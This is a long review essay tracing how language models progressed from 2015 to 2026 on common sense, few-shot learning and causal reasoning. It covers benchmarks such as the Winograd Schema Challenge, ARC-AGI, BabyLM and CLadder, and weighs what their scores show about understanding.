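"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The program gets one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50 percent on average. So does any simple rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, because it gives the same answer for both sentences. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen.

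The designers tried to rule out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. They rejected a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women get pregnant. In a good pair, the two sentences differ by a word or two, and those words appear in similar contexts. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics could then lead a program to change its answer. They concluded that a program would have to work out what was going on, using knowledge not in the sentence.

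Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

At first the test seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. They held a contest in 2016 whose first round consisted of 60 pronoun problems, and the best of six programs got 58 percent right. According to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, they awarded no prize and never held the second round. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected later results on a standard set of 273 sentences:

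| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models of the older recurrent design | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training | 88.3% |

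BERT and RoBERTa are early transformer language models. Vid Kocijan built the BERT system as a graduate student, much as Hovy had predicted. People scored 92.1 percent on about half of these sentences.

As the scores approached human level, Sakaguchi and colleagues built a larger and harder test, *WinoGrande* (2019). Online workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and an algorithm removed those that simple classifiers could solve from statistical clues. People got 94 percent of the remaining problems right, and the best model got 79.1 percent. A model with further training on several common sense tests reached 91.3 percent in 2021, and GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 87.5 percent, as *WinoWhat* (2025) reports. Some of the problems were also poor. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths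 "were square", though the sentence has already described both shapes.

Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, who helped write *The Defeat*, agreed that the models had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. They had made a test that was easy for people and easy to grade, and had wrongly assumed that a machine could pass it only by reasoning as people do. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Other researchers had found that scores fell considerably when they graded more strictly and removed leftover clues.

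This verdict is fair for models that trained on thousands of pronoun problems. It is less convincing for GPT-3, which had no such training, and Kocijan and colleagues noted that the research on leftover clues did not cover models like it. They also wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards the larger problem. They suggested free-form questions about long documents, or new tasks explained in words, as better tests. Language models can now do both, though not always reliably.

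### Everyday facts without axioms

In 2015, Davis and Marcus had good reasons to doubt that a program could pick up common sense by reading. They thought much of this knowledge was "largely unverbalized", so people couldn't easily write it down. Much of it also concerns rare situations. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but hardly any text mentions this.

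Programs that collected facts from the web seemed to confirm their doubts. After running for five years, one called NELL had found 9,047 instances of "amphibian" but none of "poem". Another program, when asked what is located in wood, gave answers that included the *Lewis and Clark Law Review*. These programs looked for sentences that state facts, but people rarely bother to state common sense facts.

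A language model can answer the question about the hole without being given the statement. It can learn what pins and carrots are like from predicting sentences about pricked fingers and sliced carrots, just as it does with keys and locks. The computer scientist Yejin Choi argued in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that machines should reason this way in language, working out what they need on the spot, instead of relying on logic alone.

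*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that by 2026 language models were close to human level on most of the older common sense tests. One of those tests is about practical physical knowledge, such as the best way to cut a piece of glass.

McCarthy and the builders of Cyc were right that a machine needs a huge amount of everyday knowledge, but nobody had to write it down as axioms. The logic itself worked well enough, but the approach got stuck on reading sentences and picking out the relevant facts, as a 2019 experiment described by Kocijan and colleagues shows. A reasoning program solved 84.2 percent of Winograd sentences when people translated each one into its notation and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software did the translation, the program solved fewer than half.

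The verdict for everyday facts is "closed mainly by scaling". GPT-3, essentially a much larger GPT-2 trained on more data, got 88.3 percent of the Winograd sentences right, compared with 70.7 percent for GPT-2.

### Knowing which facts matter

The company Opper AI asked 53 models a question like this: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 100 metres away, should they walk or drive? Tang reports that most recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

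The question closely resembles McCarthy's airport example from 1958. One of his premises was the location of the car, so a program reasoning from those premises had to take it into account. But McCarthy had picked the premises himself, whereas a language model has to find the relevant fact among everything it has learned. Tang attributes the mistake to the fact that walking is the best answer for most nearby places.

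In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times in each of six conditions. Without further instructions, the model never answered correctly. When Jo added details about the user's car, including where it was parked, the score rose to 30 percent. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85 percent without supplying any facts about the car, so the model already had the fact it needed.

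That remedy is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the next version, Sonnet 4.6, was right in all 100 trials with the same kind of instructions. When those instructions were only one part of a long prompt written for a commercial product, it was right in 6 of 20 trials with one such prompt and in none with another.

Tang wrote 100 questions with similar traps. One asks whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. GPT-4o answered 39.7 percent correctly, the newer GPT-5.4 answered 70.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning answered 80.3 percent. Extended reasoning added only about three points, and on some types of question it made the answers worse. Tang meant the questions to be trivial for people but did not formally test people on them.

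SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations, allows a rough comparison of people and models. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, but according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page they answered only some of the questions. An earlier copy of the SimpleBench site lists 41.7 percent for o1-preview and 76.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Fable later scored 81.9 percent, which is effectively a tie with the human average given how few people were tested.

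Researchers who look for requests that fool models can still find them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, with numbers added to prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, spotting the problem and refusing to go along with it in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight of the models scored below 30 percent. Scores fell when requests contained more numbers. But Wu and colleagues kept the versions that had fooled a model, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

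One reading of these failures, held by Wu and colleagues, is that models have the knowledge but apply it unreliably. Models sometimes noticed that a request was impossible and helped anyway. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the fact alone, and each model got more than 90 percent right. This is limited evidence, because the retest covered only cases where the models had already noticed the problem. It left out the answers that never raised the problem, which made up 31 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60 percent for four of the other models.

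Another of their experiments is more persuasive. When they told two models to check first whether a task was feasible, without saying what might be wrong with it, scores on the whole test rose substantially. A model must know something about slotted spoons to find the flaw in a plan to carry water in one.

The other reading is that this was never the same ability as human common sense. People don't need a reminder to think about the goal, and bringing up the right fact unprompted is arguably most of what common sense is. A friend who knew that cars have to be at the car wash, but regularly advised people to walk there, would get little credit for knowing it. On this view, irrelevant numbers and long prompts hurt performance so much because the model is responding to surface features of the question.

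Recent results fit the first reading better than the second, which would lead one to expect failures to persist as models improve, or to shift to new questions as fast as developers fix the old ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents a Google DeepMind test of 544 easy prompts in groups of four variants. The researchers built the groups around questions that at least one leading model had got wrong that spring. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt and did not fail completely in any group. But on average they were right every time in only 85.8 percent of the groups. The best model, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time in 92.4 percent.

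Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), even if its mistakes are random. That looks like unreliability rather than a missing ability, although only 16 of the 544 prompts are specifically about common sense and physical reasoning. Failures may also have become harder to find. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more.

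The verdict on knowing which facts matter is therefore "tests passed, ability disputed". The best models do about as well as people on ordinary trick questions, but a determined researcher could still fool the models of spring 2026 about half the time. Bar-Hillel was wrong to think that no program could pick out the relevant facts from a huge store, though he correctly identified the part that would take longest.

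### Physics in pictures and video

A language model can learn from text that a book fits only in a gap at least as wide as the book, but it needs visual input to determine whether a particular shelf has such a gap.

In October 2026, Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presented a test of this kind, which the company had built with Scale AI. It has 522 open-ended questions about 288 images and 234 short videos. They include whether two more books would fit on a shelf, which way the wind is blowing a flag, and whether the cage around an engine's shaft turns when the shaft does. An answer counts only if it meets every point that human graders set out in advance. These are some of the scores, in percent:

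| | All questions | Images | Video | Physical and spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 36.0 | 41.1 |

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), the paper behind the test, reports only modest gains from longer reasoning and tool use. New models bring larger gains. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2 percent, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6 percent.

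It is hard to tell how many of these mistakes are about physics. One question shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains are bearing its weight. Three leading models said no because the chains hang slack, but the chains are taut. A slack chain would carry no load, so the models reasoned correctly but misread the picture. In Google DeepMind's test, too, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. In the engine question, however, the models could have misunderstood how the machine works, because they said the cage would turn with the shaft although it is bolted to the casing.

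The verdict on intuitive physics is "open" because models can answer many physical questions in words but fall far short of people when judging a scene by looking at it.

This matters most for robots. Davis and Marcus imagined a cleaning robot that meets a cat and must not run it over, sweep it up, or put it away on a shelf. The problem is easy when posed as a question in words. In an unfamiliar home, the robot has to notice the cat, predict where it will go, and realise that it matters, all from video and without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 answered little more than a third of the video questions correctly, even with as much time to think as it needed.

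## Learning from few examples, 2015 to 2026

Lake and colleagues used two problems to show how much less data people need than machines. One was learning a new handwritten character from a single example, and the other was learning to play the Atari game Frostbite. Comparisons like these mix the amount of data needed to train a system from scratch with the number of examples a trained system needs to learn a new task. For the game-playing networks of 2016, the two were almost the same, because they were trained from scratch on each game. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read, but can then learn a new word from one sentence.

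### A character seen once

Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting. They can also copy it, divide it into pen strokes, and invent another that fits the same alphabet. Neural networks could already read handwritten digits about as well as people, with an error rate of 0.2 percent, but they trained on 6,000 examples of each digit.

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a test called Omniglot, for which 20 people had drawn each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In the main task, a person or program is shown one character and has to find the same one among 20 characters from its alphabet, all in someone else's handwriting. People made mistakes 4.5 percent of the time, the best neural network in the comparison 8.0 percent, and the researchers' own program 3.3 percent. Their program had learned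 from other alphabets how people draw, and it worked out a likely sequence of pen strokes for each character.

The three published a progress report in 2019. Neural networks had become better at recognising characters, but partly because researchers had made the task easier, for instance by mixing characters from different alphabets, which look less alike. There was less progress on copying characters, dividing them into strokes and inventing new ones. A person can do all of this after seeing one example, and the report concluded that the new methods were still far from learning concepts that way.

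### Two hours of Frostbite

DeepMind's DQN had done badly at Frostbite despite hundreds of hours of play. Improved versions reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional gamer's score, but they still learned slowly. After two hours, the first improved version scored below 3.5 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for random moves, and after 231 hours it had reached only 46 percent. Two members of Lake's group tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 points in single sessions, compared with the professional's average of 4,335.

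Researchers then adopted a standard test that allows two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented EfficientZero, the first system to reach human level on this test by the usual measures, with a mean score of 194 percent of the human score and a median of 109 percent. EfficientZero learns a model of the game, a network that predicts the result of each action. It can then use the model to compare sequences of moves without using up any of its two hours of play.

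In 2023 a system called BBF, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, did about as well without planning ahead. It used a much larger network and adjusted the weights eight times for every action in the game, whereas DQN adjusted them once every four actions. So many adjustments on so little data can leave a network stuck on its early experience, so BBF's designers partly reset the weights at intervals.

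However, both systems scored well below the professional's 4,335 points on Frostbite itself. EfficientZero scored about 300 and BBF about 2,400. High scores on other games made up for this in the averages.

A high score also doesn't show that what a system has learned will still work if the game changes. Marcus's example was an experiment with Breakout by Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) at the company Vicarious. They trained A3C, a DeepMind method more efficient than DQN, on the normal game. Then they moved the paddle up slightly, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and tested A3C without retraining it. It did far worse, although a person would hardly notice the higher paddle. Vicarious's own system, which represented the game as objects and rules of cause and effect, kept much of its skill. But it received the objects as input, while A3C normally had to find them in the pixels.

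### Learning from the prompt

Marcus had also complained that deep learning could not learn an abstraction from a definition. With a language model, one can simply put the definition in the prompt:

> A schmister is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Ana has two siblings, Luis, who is 15, and Rosa, who is 17. Does Ana have a schmister?

A current model will answer that she does, and that it is Rosa, without any change to its weights. The network computes each word of the answer from the whole prompt, so it can use the definition that appears a few words before the question. Researchers call this in-context learning.

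This also works when the prompt gives examples instead of a definition. Suppose the prompt says "Rosa, sister, 17: yes", "Luis, brother, 15: no" and "Eva, sister, 30: no", and ends with "Carla, sister, 12:". The most likely continuation is "yes". The examples don't settle whether a sister of 25 would count, so a model can only guess, as a person would.

Nobody designed the first large language models to learn from a few examples. They probably acquired the ability because ordinary text is full of small learning problems. A manual defines a term and then uses it, and a textbook works through one exercise before setting another like it. A network that picks up the pattern from the first part will predict the second part better, so training favours weights that make the network learn quickly from earlier text. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, therefore acts as a slow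 kind of learning that produces a faster one. This is much like the "learning to learn" on the list by Lake's group. Lake and Baroni later deliberately trained a small network to learn this way, teaching it to recombine made-up words.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and made in-context learning widely known. With some solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit additions. On a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a version of BERT trained specially for those tests and 89.0 for the best specially trained system. In a test with made-up words, GPT-3 was told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence with the word. But it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word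 had the same meaning in two sentences. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones, which suggests that scaling produced much of the ability.

Brown and colleagues pointed out that a model might only be recognising a task it already knew from its training data, rather than learning a new one from the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found some support for this. They gave models examples with randomly chosen answers, such as film reviews marked positive or negative whatever their content, and the models did almost as well as with correct answers. The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing what kind of task it was. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed all the answers, so that good reviews were marked negative. Small models went on giving the usual answers, but the largest followed the reversed examples, so they must have learned something from the prompt.

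### ARC as a test of new rules

Chollet's ARC puzzles are a harder test of learning from few examples because each has its own rule. In one puzzle, black areas enclosed by green lines turn yellow in the output. The solver has to notice that areas with a gap in their border stay black, and apply the rule to a new grid.

Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has run competitions on these puzzles. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles more often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. These are some of the results on puzzles that the organisers had not published:

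| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3 | 75.7% | about $200 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | by March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | by March 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | Winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | by March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
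| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% | – |

The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, and the 2025 winner's score comes from the ARC Prize results page. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 and that three other teams also passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize. The competition entries had to run offline, so they could not use the largest commercial models. In a 2024 New York University study, people solved an average of 64 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

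Scaling alone had done little for these scores. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and four years later the larger GPT-4o solved only 5 percent. Within months, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent. Competition teams made progress by training a network further on each puzzle's own examples, along with rotated and recoloured copies, before it gave an answer. The survey also found that larger models do not outperform smaller ones in proportion to their size.

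Some of the improvement came from practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI had included many of the public puzzles in o3's training data. In late 2025 the organisers gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers and noticed that it referred to the colours those numbers stand for in ARC, although the prompt didn't mention colours. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles still has to find the rule in a new one, but the training makes it much better at guessing what sort of rule to look for. Scores on the puzzles are not adjusted for such practice, although Chollet's definition of intelligence would require it.

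### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. In this respect it is closer to Frostbite than to the earlier puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, one for official evaluations and one for the competition.

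The organisers score each completed level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, bases the human figure on people who were playing the game for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, since only actions in the game count. The test therefore measures how much experience a trained model needs, but not how much training data or computation it uses.

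When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games, people scored 100 percent and the leading models scored 0.26 percent. The scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that finished every level but took twenty times as many actions as people would score 0.25 percent. We therefore can't tell from the low score how many levels the models finished.

Results soon proved to depend heavily on what a model could remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each move. Once OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed it when it became too long, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

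The organisers now publish results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the developer's own software also preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September, and Faisal those for December:

| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
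| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The standard set-up is better for comparing models, since they all get the same software. The other set-up is fairer for comparing a model with a person, because human players can remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, but the run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set.

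According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning its moves. This resembles the model building that Lake's group considered central to human learning. Its notes also look a little like the programs that Chollet expected a solver to search for, although here a language model wrote them.

The verdict on the number of examples a trained system needs is "closed with a further idea added", at least for tasks that fit into a prompt or a simple game. Scaling alone let models learn a new word from its definition. To learn an unfamiliar rule or game as quickly as a person, they also needed training in long reasoning and software that lets them keep that reasoning. Models still usually lose what they have learned when the conversation ends.

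### How much data the training takes

A child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That comes to 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve. Developers of the leading models rarely say how much text they train on, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an open model from 2025. That is several hundred thousand times the higher figure for the child.

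Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has challenged researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models did about as well at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, which had trained on trillions of words. But most of the models scored below 55 percent on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would score 50. Another study from the same workshop found that such models are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. So 100 million words seem to teach a network much of English grammar but not much about the world.

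In the main 100-million-word track, no 2025 entry had a better overall score than a baseline built on the previous year's winner. The most successful methods changed the network's design or what it had to predict. Many teams tried presenting easier material first, as one might with a child, but this was less effective.

The 2026 competition kept the limit and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry that ranked first in that track when its developers submitted it, 11 points above their baseline. They used a large language model to summarise the training text and translate it into the other two languages. The technique is useful, but the large model had already trained on far more than 100 million words, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model could learn from the original text alone.

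Comparing word counts may be unfair, because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. But as with the similar objection about Frostbite, this may only mean that machines need something that does the same job. BabyLM's organisers have tried adding pictures, but the only entry in that track in 2025 did worse than the baselines. The organisers suspect this may be partly because, under the track's rules, the images were supplied already processed.

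Results on ARC are more encouraging. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer trained only on ARC's own puzzles, about a thousand of them, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2's. Faisal reports that by December 2026 another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. But both models can solve only the kind of puzzle they were built for.

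The two quantities are also connected. Today's models can learn a new task from a handful of examples because they have already trained on an enormous number of others. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the BabyLM models on some tasks with a prompt alone, without examples or further training for each task, but concluded that the models had trained on too little text for reliable in-context learning to develop. They cite research on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In-context learning seems to depend on induction heads, which develop only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, many times what a child hears. The verdict on the data needed for training is therefore "open". This matters more for subjects on which little data exists than for those on which people have written a great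 deal.

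## Cause and effect, 2018 to 2026

Causal reasoning came closest to being on all six lists, and Judea Pearl argued mathematically that more data could not supply it. His three levels of questions are association (what one thing suggests about another), intervention (what an action would do) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). No amount of data from one level is generally enough to answer questions at the next.

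### One table, two explanations

Suppose a hospital has these records of 200 patients:

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Mild cases | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 100 | 72 |

Treated patients recovered less often than untreated patients, at 58 percent compared with 72 percent. But if doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients who were already severely ill, this comparison is misleading for the same reason as in the earlier drug example. Treating all 200 patients would give a recovery rate of 70 percent, compared with 60 percent if none were treated.

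The same table could have a different explanation. Suppose the doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and recorded the severity a week later. Then the treatment made people worse, since 80 of the 100 treated patients became severe cases, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated ones. The overall comparison is the right one in this case, and treating everyone would lower the recovery rate from 72 to 58 percent. A million records with the same percentages would fit both explanations equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the severity or the treatment came first, which the table doesn't show.

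A randomised trial would show whether to use the treatment, but not what it did for a particular patient. If 50 percent of patients in a trial on severe cases recover with the treatment and 40 percent without it, the treatment may save 10 patients in 100 and harm nobody, or it may save 50 and harm 40 who would otherwise have recovered. Both would produce the same results, but the chance that a treated patient who recovered did so because of the treatment is 20 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

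### Ways round the limit

Pearl argued that a system that only fits observed data stays at the level of association, whatever it optimises, and concluded that human-level AI could not come solely from such systems. Pearl thought no learning machine of 2018 could answer questions such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to current systems. It classes virtually all language models as systems that learn only from observation, and calls it a "mathematical impossibility" for such systems to get beyond association without additional causal knowledge.

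The mathematics is correct, but language models get additional causal knowledge from their training text. The hospital's table contains no causal claims, while medical journals contain many, along with the results of trials. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) described this as a loophole in the theorem behind Pearl's levels. A researcher can infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They conjectured that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the answer, and compared them to parrots. They suggested that understanding means learning from measurements rather than from reading an article. By that standard, most people don't understand that smoking causes cancer, because they know it only from other people.

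Reinforcement learning is another way around the limit, since the system acts and observes the results. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches Pearl's levels with kinds of machine learning. It puts learning from fixed data at the first level and "bandits" at the second, and leaves the entry for counterfactuals blank. A bandit program repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the reward for the one it chose.

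Readers had already argued about this in the comments on Richard Ngo's 2018 post on critiques of deep learning. LessWrong keeps part of the exchange under *All of Ilya Shpitser's Comments + Replies*. Ilya Shpitser, a causality researcher who had published with Pearl, wrote that causal inference is generally not a regression problem (a matter of fitting a function to data), so a bigger network would still be the wrong tool. A commenter called interstice replied that deep reinforcement learning could play the video game Dota, which seems to require quite complex causal thinking. Nobody had programmed in a causal model, but interstice thought the network had learned something that did the same job because this was the simplest way to solve a general class of problems.

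Shpitser agreed that reinforcement learning could handle causes, since it can run practically unlimited experiments in a toy world. But Shpitser considered deep learning only a subroutine in that case, and saw no reason to give it all the credit. Their real disagreement was over how much else a network needs. Interstice saw at least a 10 percent chance that slightly better reinforcement learning and very large networks would be enough for human-level AI. Shpitser was sure that these methods would "run out of steam" first, and offered to bet on it. Interstice suggested a bet on human-level AI within 25 years, but Shpitser wanted a nearer date. Interstice then suggested a bet on a running robot within five years, but Shpitser would not have been surprised to see one by then.

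Shpitser's explanation of why reinforcement learning works still seems right, but the prediction looks much worse than it did in 2018. Developers now combine the two methods in language models, which can also run their own experiments when working as agents.

### Recalling known causes

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did very well on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. The task is to say which variable in each pair causes the other, which is hard for statistical methods that use only the measurements. Guessing would get 50 percent right. According to *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), only one of six methods in a 2016 comparison got about 70 percent right, and the others got between 40 and 60 percent.

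The language models received only the names of the variables. Zečević and colleagues objected that a high score under these conditions doesn't show that the models can infer causes. One of their examples paired the week of a measurement with the protein content of a cow's milk, and anyone can tell without data that the protein content doesn't affect the week.

Researchers have also tested whether models can draw whole causal graphs, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, including one of Kıcıman's co-authors, showed that models such as GPT-4 had memorised some of the standard graphs. Given only a dataset's name and list of variables, a model could reproduce every arrow in three of them. On a scale where 1 means a perfect graph, a method based on a language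 model scored 0.93 on Asia, a small standard graph about lung disease, but 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that was published after the model's training data ended.

Some of that drop may come from the graph, because the five experts behind it often disagreed and it includes any arrow that two of them supported. The score rose to 0.67 when the researchers combined the model's graph with a statistical method. The method normally removes the link between two variables if they appear independent in the data, but here it had to keep the links the language model had proposed. This is close to the combination of data and causal models that Pearl wanted, except that the causal model came from a language model. But no method scored above 0.07 on a graph of 63 variables about complications of COVID-19.

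Memorisation doesn't fully explain how language models perform on causal graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano could recite the Asia graph almost perfectly, but got only two of the 15 arrows right in another well-known graph. *DMCD* (2026) had a language model propose graphs from descriptions of the variables, and its checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. A model trained on text about valves and pressure can make a reasonable guess about how they affect each other in a factory that the text never described. This goes beyond recall, but it still depends on causal knowledge from text.

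An agent that analyses data could also recall the published result instead of estimating it. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) tested an agent on a classic study of job training, in which an experiment had put the benefit at $1,794. The agent had to estimate the effect from non-experimental data alone. Because the figure is so well known, Chou et al. had to rule out that the agent was repeating it from memory.

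### Calculating from a given causal model

Putting all the necessary information in the question avoids the problem of recall. Zečević and colleagues did this with chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45 percent of 20 such questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It can't have read about these, but it may have seen many arguments of the same form. The researchers also warned that their earlier questions might have been in its training data.

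CLadder, a test from 2023, is harder. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and asks a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 originally scored 52.2 percent and GPT-4 62.0 percent. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. These are some of the results, in percent:

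| | All questions | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Simple classifier | 86.8 | 48.6 |

The classifier in the last row was trained on similar questions and did no causal reasoning. It used features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability was larger than the second. For many questions about the effect of a treatment, comparing the two probabilities is enough to answer correctly. For another type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is negative.

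Clarke and colleagues concluded that language models had most likely learned shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. When the researchers removed the causal graph and the story's background, the scores of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without the numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

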